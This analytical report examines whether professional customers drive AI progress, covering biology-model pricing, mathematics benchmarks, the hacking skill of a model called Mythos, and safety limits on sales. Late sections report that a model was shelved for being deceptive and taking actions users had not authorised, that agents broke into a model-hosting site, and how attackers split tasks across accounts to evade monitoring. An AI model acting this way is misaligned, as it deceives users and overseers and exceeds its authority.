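OpenAI charged twice as much for its security model as for the general model of the same generation, but charged no premium for its biology model, Rosalind. Rosalind's price may be artificially low, because OpenAI's *ChatGPT rate card enterprise token based pricing* describes it as promotional until at least the end of 2026. OpenAI may be trying to win customers before it raises the price. OpenAI also sells Rosalind only to organisations it has approved, partly to prevent misuse, which leaves fewer possible buyers.

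At these prices, a drug company that replaced Astra with Rosalind would spend ten times as much only if it used ten times as many tokens. But a better model may need fewer tokens per task. The June version of Rosalind used 31% fewer than GPT-5.5 on GeneBench. At that rate, a company would have to run more than 14 times as many analyses to spend ten times as much.

Anthropic didn't charge separately for Claude Science either. It included the app in its existing Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans, so a biologist on a flat-rate subscription can use it without paying more. It also offered up to 50 research projects up to $30,000 each in credits, for a maximum of $1.5 million.

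Drug companies can value expertise highly even when the price of models is low. The American company Eli Lilly agreed to pay up to $2.75 billion to extend its work with Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company that uses AI to design drugs, according to BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch*. Buyers in such deals usually pay most of the money only if the drugs progress. Lilly was therefore paying for possible medicines, whereas an AI lab that bills by the token earns the same amount whether an idea is useful or useless.

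In CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*, Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, says he thinks Lilly would pay hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars to make its arthritis drug 2% better. But he says Anthropic "hasn't figured out yet" how its work in pharmaceutical research will become lucrative.

### What Anthropic tells investors

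Anthropic's prospectus names three economic opportunities, according to the investment newsletter Cabot Wealth: knowledge work worth more than $40 trillion a year, cybersecurity, and the life sciences, for which it cites $2 trillion in spending by pharmaceutical companies this year. These figures are a seller's estimates of the largest market it could aim at.

The $2 trillion is also a poor guide to what drug companies might spend on models that are better at biochemistry. According to MedCity News (2026), the industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year bringing new treatments to market. Most trial spending goes on things that no model can replace, such as treating and monitoring patients.

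The prospectus also includes a case study of Bristol Myers Squibb, an American drug company that reportedly cut the time it needed to answer a "real-world evidence question" from two months to five minutes. These questions are about how treatments work outside clinical trials, and answering them means finding and analysing data such as health records. Anthropic selected the case, and the figure doesn't show whether the answers were as good as before or what the company paid for them.

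Bristol Myers Squibb's agreement with Anthropic covers more than 30,000 employees. The company's first priority for Claude is software development, followed by clinical and operational work, according to OPEN MINDS's *Bristol Myers Squibb & Anthropic Agreement*. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences research and development, told the Wall Street Journal that the aim was to use AI in every part of running such a company, not just in designing drugs (Quartz, 2026). A large contract with a drug company may therefore mostly pay for code and office work. If the company's spending rose tenfold after a new model came out, the cause could easily be that the model was better at programming.

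### Mission or early investment

On Cheeky Pint, Collison said he found it hard to picture Anthropic developing a Claude for oil and gas exploration. Amodei replied that Anthropic wasn't passionate about it. He also said the company probably works on science and biomedicine "out of proportion to its immediate profitability".

Oil companies are also professional users with difficult technical problems and plenty of money. If willingness to pay alone determined what Anthropic worked on, the company would have a strong reason to work on geology. Amodei then gave an example from defence. Anthropic had won a contract with the American military and intelligence agencies worth up to $200 million, and he said that getting another $200 million from a coding startup would have taken about a tenth of the effort. He presented this as evidence that the company chooses some work out of conviction. Such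 work can also bring other benefits, such as influence with the government, but it evidently isn't an easy source of revenue.

Other evidence suggests that biology matters to Anthropic for its own sake. The company calls faster scientific progress a core part of its public benefit mission, and in August 2026 Amodei wrote that it would be possible to cure most human diseases within about five to ten years. Anthropic has also started its own programme to find treatments for neglected diseases, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. Drug companies usually neglect a disease because the patients can't pay much, so demand is unlikely to be Anthropic's reason for working on these diseases. The choice does have one commercial advantage, because it keeps Anthropic from competing with the drug companies that buy Claude.

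Amodei could reply that Anthropic is investing ahead of demand. His remark was about immediate profitability, and he described coding as an early indicator of what would happen in other fields, where customers adopt AI more slowly. Anthropic's $400 million purchase of the biotechnology company Coefficient Bio makes more sense as a bet on a large future market than as a response to current sales. OpenAI's decision to build Rosalind is some evidence that another lab expects drug companies to pay.

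This reply is reasonable, but if Anthropic is acting on a forecast, the current behaviour of drug companies hasn't caused its work on biology, and we will have to wait to see whether they pay as expected. A lab that wanted to cure diseases would make many of the same investments as one that expected to profit from curing them. The two would behave differently if several years passed without much revenue, because the mission would then be Anthropic's only reason to continue.

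Customers may still be responsible for the work in another way, because programmers and their employers pay for much of it. Amodei's argument about speed could then hold even though the drug company in his example had little to do with the work.

### Why better biochemistry may not be worth ten times more

Much of the time it takes to find a medicine is spent in laboratories and clinical trials. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the Swiss drug company Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board, divides the delays into informational, operational and biological ones. According to MedCity News, he told an audience that the biological part, running experiments in cells, animals and people, makes up about 60% of the timeline, and that "we're stuck with" it.

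As an invented example, suppose a drug takes ten years to develop. The company spends one year choosing a biological target and designing molecules, three years testing them in cells and animals, five years on human trials, and one year on reports and regulatory review. A model with an undergraduate's knowledge halves the first stage, so the drug takes 9.5 years. A model with a PhD student's knowledge cuts that stage to a tenth of a year, so the drug takes 9.1 years.

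With the PhD-level model, the first stage runs five times as fast as with the weaker model, but the whole programme is only 4% shorter. Compared with using no model, the PhD-level model saves 0.9 years and the weaker one saves 0.5, so if the company pays for time saved, the PhD-level model is worth 1.8 times as much. Even a perfect model could save only the whole first year, which would make it worth twice as much as the weaker one. The PhD-level model would be worth ten times as much as the weaker one only if the weaker one saved less than five weeks.

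Writing reports faster can save almost as much time as moving from the undergraduate model to the PhD one, which saves about 21 weeks in this example. If two trial reports each delay the programme by ten weeks, and Claude cuts each delay to one week, the company saves 18 weeks. This makes Novo Nordisk's decision to begin with documents look sensible, especially since it could check the results within days.

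Narasimhan's estimate is more optimistic than the example: he said tools like Claude Science could shorten the path to approval from about 12 years to seven or eight. But biology's 60% share of 12 years is 7.2 years, so reaching eight years would mean removing five-sixths of the remaining time, and reaching seven would also mean speeding up some of the biology. Most of the saving would have to come from data handling, administration and paperwork as well as scientific reasoning. Chris Boerner, the chief executive of Bristol Myers Squibb, warned against overselling what AI can do in the near term.

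Besides saving time, better biochemistry could help a company choose drugs that are more likely to work. Narasimhan suggested that AI might double the industry's success rate, from around 8% to 16%. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) gives a similar current rate of one in ten for drugs entering clinical trials.

If each drug that enters trials costs $100 million, another invented figure, a company with an 8% success rate spends $1.25 billion on trials for each approved drug, and one with a 16% success rate spends $625 million. A model that made this difference would be worth far more than the rise from $5 million to $50 million a year in the earlier drug company example. If the weaker model didn't improve the success rate, the better one could easily be worth more than ten times as much. Amodei's figure is therefore plausible if better biochemistry leads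 to better choices of drug, and much less plausible if it only makes the same choices faster.

So far, there is little evidence of better choices. Narasimhan said that AI has largely not solved the problem of deciding whether a biological target is the right one. Reading more papers may not solve it if the answer depends on facts about how a disease behaves in people that no experiment has yet established. In that case, a drug company might gain more from a new dataset than from a model that reasons better about existing data.

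The company would also have trouble noticing that a model had improved its choices. A programmer finds out within minutes whether code runs, but a drug company that chooses a target in 2026 may not learn whether it was right until the 2030s. By then the AI lab will have replaced the model many times. This delay also makes the skill hard to train, because the AI lab can't wait years for a trial result to score each attempt. It can train on faster substitutes, such as whether a molecule binds to a protein in lab tests, but many molecules that bind still fail in patients.

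### Separating expertise from everything else

To test whether drug companies pay for expertise, a lab would have to improve a model's biology skills while keeping its coding, writing, reliability, speed and price the same, and see whether spending on the model for biology work rises. General upgrades, such as the one from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, can't show this because they improve many abilities at once.

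A specialist model comes closer to providing a test. OpenAI could give some approved companies a version of Rosalind with additional training in biochemistry and leave others with the old version for six months. It would need to check that the two versions did equally well at other work and used similar numbers of tokens for the same task. It would then compare what the two groups spent on research, excluding work on software and documents.

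The total bill would be misleading even then. Suppose a company spends $900,000 a year on code and reports and $100,000 on choosing drug targets. After the model gets better at biology, the company's spending on targets rises to $1 million and the rest stays the same. Its total bill rises only from $1 million to $1.9 million, but, as Amodei predicted, it pays ten times as much for the work that needs biochemistry.

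Rosalind's price offers a simpler test. If OpenAI ends the promotion and charges more for Rosalind than for an equally capable general model, drug companies will have to decide whether its specialization in biology is worth the higher price.

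## Capabilities that advanced without paying customers

Unlike drug companies, which could pay a lot for models that are better at biochemistry, research mathematicians can't pay much. Yet models improved enormously at research mathematics between mid-2025 and autumn 2026. If paying customers decided which abilities improve, mathematics should have fallen well behind accounting and contract law.

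### Research mathematics

OpenAI offers 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. If they each paid $200 a month, OpenAI would receive $240 million a year, less than Anthropic earned in a day and a half in the third quarter of 2026. Trading firms and chip designers also use advanced mathematics, but they rarely need a proof of an open conjecture.

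Many mathematicians use the models anyway. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 4% of new mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged using AI in April 2026. By August, 25% did, and 6% credited AI with a substantial part of the research.

Epoch AI tracks the models' progress with FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, with the hardest in Tier 4. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula. It gets one point for a correct answer, even if it can't prove that the answer is right, and nothing otherwise.

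| Model | Released | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 6.3% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 19% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 38% | Original |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported o4-mini's score in July 2025, when it was the highest and Claude Sonnet 4 scored zero. The other scores come from Epoch's own tests, including the Astra run that LLM Reference lists.

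Astra's score isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, two of them public. Errors in the original problems may have caused correct answers to be marked wrong, making the earlier scores too low. Epoch also began allowing models ten times as many tokens per problem in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, so o4-mini had fewer tokens to use.

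The corrections explain only part of the rise. O4-mini solved three of the 48 private problems in the original set. Even if it had also correctly answered all 12 problems that Epoch later corrected, it would have solved 15 of the 41 that remain private, or 37%. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of those 41.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions, so it could have trained on them. The results don't suggest that having them helped. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI had and 50% of the 20 that Epoch had kept back, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%, respectively, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Astra missed only one private problem, so it must have solved nearly all of those OpenAI didn't have.

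Models have also begun to solve problems that no person had solved. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had once tried to disprove it, was impressed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. That summer OpenAI published ten more results from an early version of Astra, in fields such as geometry and cryptography.

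OpenAI said that each of the ten successes cost less than $2,000 in tokens, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't disclosed how many problems it tried and failed to solve. If it tried 500 problems in total and spent $2,000 on each, the cost per success would be $100,000.

A newer benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), avoids this difficulty by fixing the problems and the budget in advance. It gives each model $300 to spend on each of 68 open Erdős problems. Astra solved only two of them (3%). Counting the failed attempts, each solution cost at most about $10,000, which is cheap for a new theorem.

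To score a point on this benchmark, a model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A person still has to confirm that the Lean version states the intended problem, and Lean can't check whether the proof's ideas are new. OpenAI published Lean versions with its ten results, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI originally said there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade.

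Results without a formal proof take much longer to check. In February, when OpenAI submitted answers to First Proof, a set of ten research problems, it said that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review" (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). In October it released 722 manuscripts and warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Experts took days to find the missing citations in one paper of nearly 250 pages, so they will need far longer to judge hundreds of papers. Until they have done so, Tier 4 is better evidence of progress than the number of manuscripts.

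### Why labs work on mathematics

Mathematics suits the labs' methods. Epoch AI notes that few fields test reasoning as clearly, because a program can verify the answers and the hardest problems are at the edge of human knowledge. A lab can use such problems to train models and to check whether a new model is better than the last. OpenAI says it tests models on open research problems during development, and one of these tests produced the disproof of Erdős's conjecture.

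OpenAI also hopes that mathematical ability will carry over to other work. In a statement on the Erdős result reported by eWeek, the company said that better mathematical reasoning can make AI "a stronger research partner" and matters beyond mathematics. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions possible benefits for medicine and engineering. If the skill carries over, an engineering company that pays for better designs is also paying for progress in mathematics, so customers have more influence on that progress than the size of the mathematics market suggests. But OpenAI hasn't published measurements of how much training on mathematics improves paid work.

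Prestige is probably another reason. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, lists its Tier 4 score next to claims about professional work. A bank's managers may not be able to judge whether a model is good at finance, but they can understand that it solved a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for 80 years. A famous result may also help with recruiting. Labs seem to be competing for credit as well as customers. In September, after OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, Willison (2026) quoted the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first.

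Labs might work on mathematics for advertising or because they hope the gains will transfer to other tasks. Both motives involve customers, but neither requires anyone to pay for mathematics. The timing also makes demand an unlikely explanation. Companies that sell training tasks reported early in 2026 that labs wanted fewer mathematics tasks and more office tasks. Tier 4 scores then rose from 38% to 97.6% in about six months. Labs may have made their own mathematics tasks, or the improvement may have come from training that had little to do with mathematics.

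### How larger training runs improve many abilities

A model can improve at biochemistry without anyone choosing that subject, because labs usually improve pretraining by using more text and more computing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab trains a model on ten trillion tokens, of which one in a thousand, or ten billion, is about biochemistry. If the next run uses ten times as much text with the same mixture, it includes 100 billion tokens about biochemistry, and also ten times as much text about law, medieval history and car repair. A larger model can also retain more of the rare details.

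Epoch AI relied on this regularity in a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind. It extrapolated the growth of computing, power and data to 2030, then estimated the effect on software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. The forecast starts from training inputs, not from what customers in the four fields would pay.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, much as an IQ test does for people. It works on the assumption that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

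expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an s of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 12%, one with 150 should score 50%, and one with 160 should score 88%. Epoch estimates the values for all models and benchmarks together, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

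Epoch's scores for separate subjects are more useful here than the index, which gives each model a single number and so can't show how closely different abilities move together. A mathematics score of 170 means a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as we'd expect from a model with an overall score of 170. In September 2026, Astra had 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had 164 overall and 167 in software engineering.

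Epoch AI estimates that the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Astra's six-point gap between mathematics and software equals about five months of general progress, and Fable's three-point lead in software equals about two and a half. Over two years the best general score rose by about 29 points. The labs' different priorities have changed the order in which they reach a given level in each subject, but the resulting gaps are much smaller than the improvement across all the models.

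Customers do seem to affect which capabilities a model is strongest in. Epoch found that Claude models have consistently done better at software engineering than their general scores predict, and worse at mathematics, although the mathematics gap had shrunk to less than a point for two models in early 2026. Anthropic earns much of its money from programmers, so we'd expect this pattern if demand influences which capabilities a developer works on.

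These comparisons have two weaknesses. The general index includes mathematics and software benchmarks, so scores on them are partly correlated with it by construction. Abilities can also improve together without a common cause. If a lab hired separate teams to train its models in law and chemistry, newer models would be better at both, even if training in one did nothing for the other. To measure the effect of scaling alone, a lab would have to train models of several sizes on the same mixture of text and test them in fields it hadn't worked on.

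### Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into computers

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The company's security team wrote that it hadn't explicitly trained the model to do this, and that the skill was "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" (quoted in Rathod, 2026). A newsletter article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, also reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on security tasks.

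The explanation is plausible because repairing software and attacking it require overlapping skills. Suppose a program crashes when someone enters a name that is too long. To repair it, a programmer must find the line responsible and work out why the extra letters spill into memory that the program uses for something else. An attacker needs the same knowledge, but then chooses the extra letters so that the program runs the attacker's instructions. Autonomy helps because a real attack usually needs many such steps. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most worried by Mythos's ability to turn separate weaknesses into a complete attack.

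The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Mythos Preview and found that, when instructed to attack and given network access, it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable systems. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. AISI called Mythos Preview a step up from earlier models in a field that was already improving quickly. In May, the institute reported that Mythos had completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

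The number of serious weaknesses that software makers disclosed also jumped. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counts about 1,500 from 21 notable organisations in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Some of the increase may have come from people looking harder after Anthropic's announcement, but it is hard to explain if the claims about the model's skill were only marketing.

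None of this shows where the skill came from. In *Thoughts on Claude Mythos*, Millidge (2026) suspects that Mythos was probably the first model to receive serious, explicit reinforcement learning for such work, and that the skill didn't come from a larger model or a research breakthrough. An AI-generated abstract of his essay adds that the model's large improvement at finding information in long documents also suggests targeted training. If he is right, Anthropic improved these skills deliberately rather than as a by-product.

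If general gains were responsible, Mythos should have improved at many things at once, and it apparently did. Anthropic's models had followed a clear trend on the company's own version of the capabilities index until Mythos rose above the trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought this unsurprising for a larger model. Rathod reports that progress became 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on where the trend is taken to break, and that there were too few hard benchmarks to measure Mythos precisely.

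That supports Anthropic's explanation, but the company could have both built a larger model and trained it for security work. A better test would compare Mythos's score on security benchmarks with what its general score predicts, as Epoch does for mathematics and software. A security score well above the prediction would support Millidge's explanation.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out about two weeks after Mythos, matched it on a range of security benchmarks, as sceptics noted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). This result is harder to interpret because the skill may appear in any model that is good enough at code, or both labs may have trained for it at the same time.

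Customers were willing to pay for Mythos once it existed. Anthropic charged selected organisations $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.5. If Anthropic's account is right, the model's skill at attacking software came before the sales. But programmers' demand had already encouraged Anthropic to improve its models at coding, and that may have helped create this skill, even though the programmers never requested it.

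### Labs with different customers

OpenAI has long depended more on consumers than Anthropic has, so if a lab needs a business focus to lead, OpenAI should have set few records.

Between March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 did, 18 models had the highest score on Epoch's index at release, counting those two. OpenAI made 13 of them, Anthropic three and Google two. Fable 5.1 and then Astra set new highs in September, bringing the totals to 14 for OpenAI, four for Anthropic and two for Google.

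The count of records is weak evidence about customers, however, because OpenAI released more models and so had more chances to set one. Up to the end of July 2026, Epoch AI had scored 42 models from OpenAI and 23 from Anthropic. The number of releases can't be the whole explanation, since 31% of OpenAI's models set a record and only 13% of Anthropic's did. OpenAI also seems to have had more computing power. Epoch estimates, very roughly, that training GPT-5 took twice as much as training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out about six months earlier.

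Not all of OpenAI's record-setting models were consumer products. Five of the 13 were "Pro" versions, which use more computing on each answer and cost more, and another was GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. Mythos Preview, which might well have given Anthropic the lead in April, isn't among the scored models.

The margins are also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro 162.5 to 161.7, but each score could be off by about three points. In another edition of Epoch's data, Fable 5 scores just below GPT-5.5 Pro and so doesn't set a record. A new leader typically kept the lead for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

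Comparing how far each lab's best model improved avoids some of these problems.

| Best score by the end of | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 128.8 | 130.0 | 127.2 |
| May 2025 | 147.1 | 143.0 | 144.6 |
| November 2025 | 150.3 | 150.0 | 153.1 |
| June 2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 | 154.6 |

Over the two years, OpenAI gained 32.9 points and Anthropic 32.5, even though the two labs have very different customers. This counts against the claim that selling to businesses makes a lab's models improve faster. Google, whose parent company earns most of its money from advertising, gained only 27.4 points, though it was ahead in November 2025.

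In the second half of the table, from May 2025 to June 2026, Anthropic gained 19.5 points and OpenAI gained 14.6, while Anthropic's sales to businesses grew rapidly. This could support Amodei's argument, but Anthropic had fallen behind after OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and catching up is usually easier than leading because a lab can copy methods that have already worked. Competition also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because if Anthropic's customers push it to improve, OpenAI has to improve too, whoever its own customers are.

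The timing of the industry's one clear acceleration suggests a technical cause. The index rose by about six points a year before reasoning models and by 14 afterwards. Epoch AI notes that the faster progress roughly coincided with these models and with the labs' growing use of reinforcement learning. It began in 2024, when Anthropic was still a small business. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was more than 80 times its 2024 revenue, while the best score on the index has continued to rise in a nearly straight line since 2024.

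That line may have stayed straight, rather than curving upwards as revenue grew, because progress gets more expensive. If each further 14 points requires five times as much spending, a lab that spends $1 billion in the first year has to spend $5 billion in the second and $25 billion in the third to keep the same pace. Professional customers could be supplying much of that money, in which case progress would have slowed without them.

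### What investors expected

Anthropic's early records can't have depended on much money from customers. Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024, when the company had hardly any revenue, and investors paid for that model. Amodei could reply that they paid because they expected professionals to become customers later.

Investors could fund a model's training because they expect professional demand, before any professional has bought anything. In an invented example, an investor is deciding whether to put $10 billion into a lab, and thinks there is a 10% chance that professional work will return $200 billion and a 20% chance that consumers will return $20 billion. The expected return is $20 billion from professionals and $4 billion from consumers. Without the professionals, the investment would lose money on average, so the lab wouldn't get the $10 billion.

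This is probably partly true, especially of the enormous sums labs have raised since 2025. But it doesn't support Amodei's conclusion about a business focus, because investors can expect the same future from a lab that currently sells to consumers. OpenAI raised money on such hopes while most of its revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions. Google could fund research from its advertising profits without persuading outside investors.

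The reply is also hard to test. Almost any company that raises money promises that people will eventually buy its product, and if such promises count as demand, demand explains every innovation. Mowery and Rosenberg made a similar objection to the studies of the 1960s and 1970s. Anthropic fits the reply poorly, since Amodei says the founders had no idea how they would make money. Its first investors may have expected large profits without a clear idea of who would pay.

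A fall in professional sales would better show why investors fund larger training runs. If they stopped funding them while models were still improving, that would mean their earlier support had depended on professional demand. If they continued because larger runs still produced better models, the expected technical gains mattered more. So far professional sales and model quality have both risen, so investors haven't had to decide whether better models alone justify the funding.

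Investors' expectations can explain the size of a lab's budget better than how the lab spends it. An investor who expects models to do most office work has a reason to fund a larger training run, but little reason to ask for a disproof of Erdős's conjecture.

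## Where safety limits override or yield to paying customers

Labs sometimes refuse to sell an ability that customers would pay for, because someone could use it to cause serious harm. These refusals are a rough test of how strong demand is. If paying customers decided what labs offer, refusals would be rare and would end as soon as they cost labs a lot of money. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held back abilities that professionals wanted, then found ways to sell many of them.

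These conflicts keep arising because some of the abilities professionals value most are dual-use, meaning they serve legitimate work but could also cause serious harm. Both an engineer protecting a bank's software and a thief attacking it need to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. To make a live vaccine, scientists grow the germ it protects against, and to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A model that refused to discuss venom or live germs would be safer, but much less useful to a drug company.

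### Abilities the labs held back

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, which is skilled at attacking software, from most customers. We don't know how much revenue it lost by doing so, but it may not have been much. Mint reports that demand for Claude Code was so strong in the spring of 2026 that Anthropic had frequent outages and ran short of computing power. As a hypothetical example, suppose an hour on a set of chips earns $10 from customers using Opus and would earn $12 from customers using Mythos. A lab with no spare chips loses only $2 an hour by withholding Mythos, because those chips still earn $10 from Opus.

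In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. It was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but with stricter safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers detect requests about subjects such as hacking or biology, and a less capable Claude model answers those requests instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. It happened to biologists far more often because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology requests.

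Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. The company could have delayed the whole model for weeks or months while it made the classifier more accurate. Instead, it chose a broad block that frustrated biologists but let everyone else start using the model. The block protected sales as well as the public, because the other users included the programmers who supply much of Anthropic's revenue.

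In August, Anthropic said Fable 5 still wasn't "usable for professional biology research and drug development". For at least two months, then, its best public model refused the kind of work that Pfizer was supposed to pay ten times more for. Anthropic evidently thought the danger outweighed the revenue. But it had not disclosed any significant income from scientific research, so it was probably giving up more future sales than current ones.

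Some Claude users balked at Fable 5's guardrails, according to Mint, which also described OpenAI as catching up with Anthropic. Sales lost to the guardrails are hard to estimate because customers had other complaints and the US government had also interfered. DIGIT reported that Anthropic was preparing to restore global access to Fable 5 around the end of June, after the government lifted export controls on the model. Any foreign sales lost to those controls are not evidence of whether Anthropic itself is willing to turn customers away.

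OpenAI's clearest refusal came in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did things that users hadn't authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

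OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers therefore waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned, depending on when in October the shelved model would have appeared, but they could use the older Astra in the meantime. OpenAI hasn't said what the delay cost. The delay may also have prevented some losses, since a company that buys an agent wants to know what the agent did.

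Both labs have also delayed training. Anthropic postponed the start of training for an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company stopped some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI model-hosting site Hugging Face in July. The company held back larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August. Scores on Epoch's index have recently risen by about 14 points a year, so delaying all of a lab's work by a month would set it back 1.2 points. These pauses probably set the labs back less because they affected only part of the work.

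The timing makes OpenAI's decision more impressive. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, and that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own measures were good enough to continue. Anthropic later suspended some security tests and higher-risk training. Strong demand for their models at the time didn't prevent either company from slowing some of its research.

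In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. It keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them, and expects their share to fall as enforcement improves. Enforcement will therefore reduce revenue, but if most of these customers were copying Claude to train their own models, stopping them protects Anthropic from competitors as well as serving safety.

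### What changed in Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented the September release as a response to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Anthropic kept the basic price per token the same but cut the price of cached input by 75%, to $0.25 per million tokens. Cached input is text the model has already processed, such as files an agent consults repeatedly.

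The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1* reports that the price cut on cached input made typical work about 25% cheaper and agents' work up to 45% cheaper. If the cut alone saved that much, cached input must have made up a third of a typical bill and 60% of the bill for the agents that saved the most.

The change to data retention affected safety more directly. With Fable 5, Anthropic had started storing customers' requests and the model's answers for 30 days. An attacker can split a job across several accounts, using one to request a map of a company's network and another to request a program that guesses passwords. Neither request looks alarming alone, so Anthropic has to store both to spot the connection. Many banks and other regulated firms had difficulty using a model on those terms.

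Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software searches them for signs of misuse and sends any warnings to the customer, whose employees decide what to do. Nobody at Anthropic has to read the records. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*, so Anthropic risked losing regulated customers if it didn't change.

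The new system wasn't ready in September. Until it was, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without any data retention, and so gave up monitoring that it had called necessary. This weakened its safeguards, though only temporarily and for a limited group. The finished system should work well against a thief who has stolen a password from a customer's employee, but less well if the customer itself is misusing the model, because the warnings go to the customer.

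Anthropic also relaxed its limits on security work. According to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*, harmless requests trigger the cyber safeguards 60% less often than before, partly because Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for weaknesses in software. The model still refuses to write exploits, the programs that attack those weaknesses. Attackers also need to find weaknesses, so the change slightly reduced protection as well as false alarms.

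Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's biology safeguards wrongly blocked 85% fewer harmless medical questions than Fable 5's did at launch. Most of this improvement probably came before Fable 5.1, because Anthropic had announced in August that an update to Fable 5 cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. The August update helped people who wanted to understand a blood test or study for an exam, but virology, toxicology and molecule design remained blocked.

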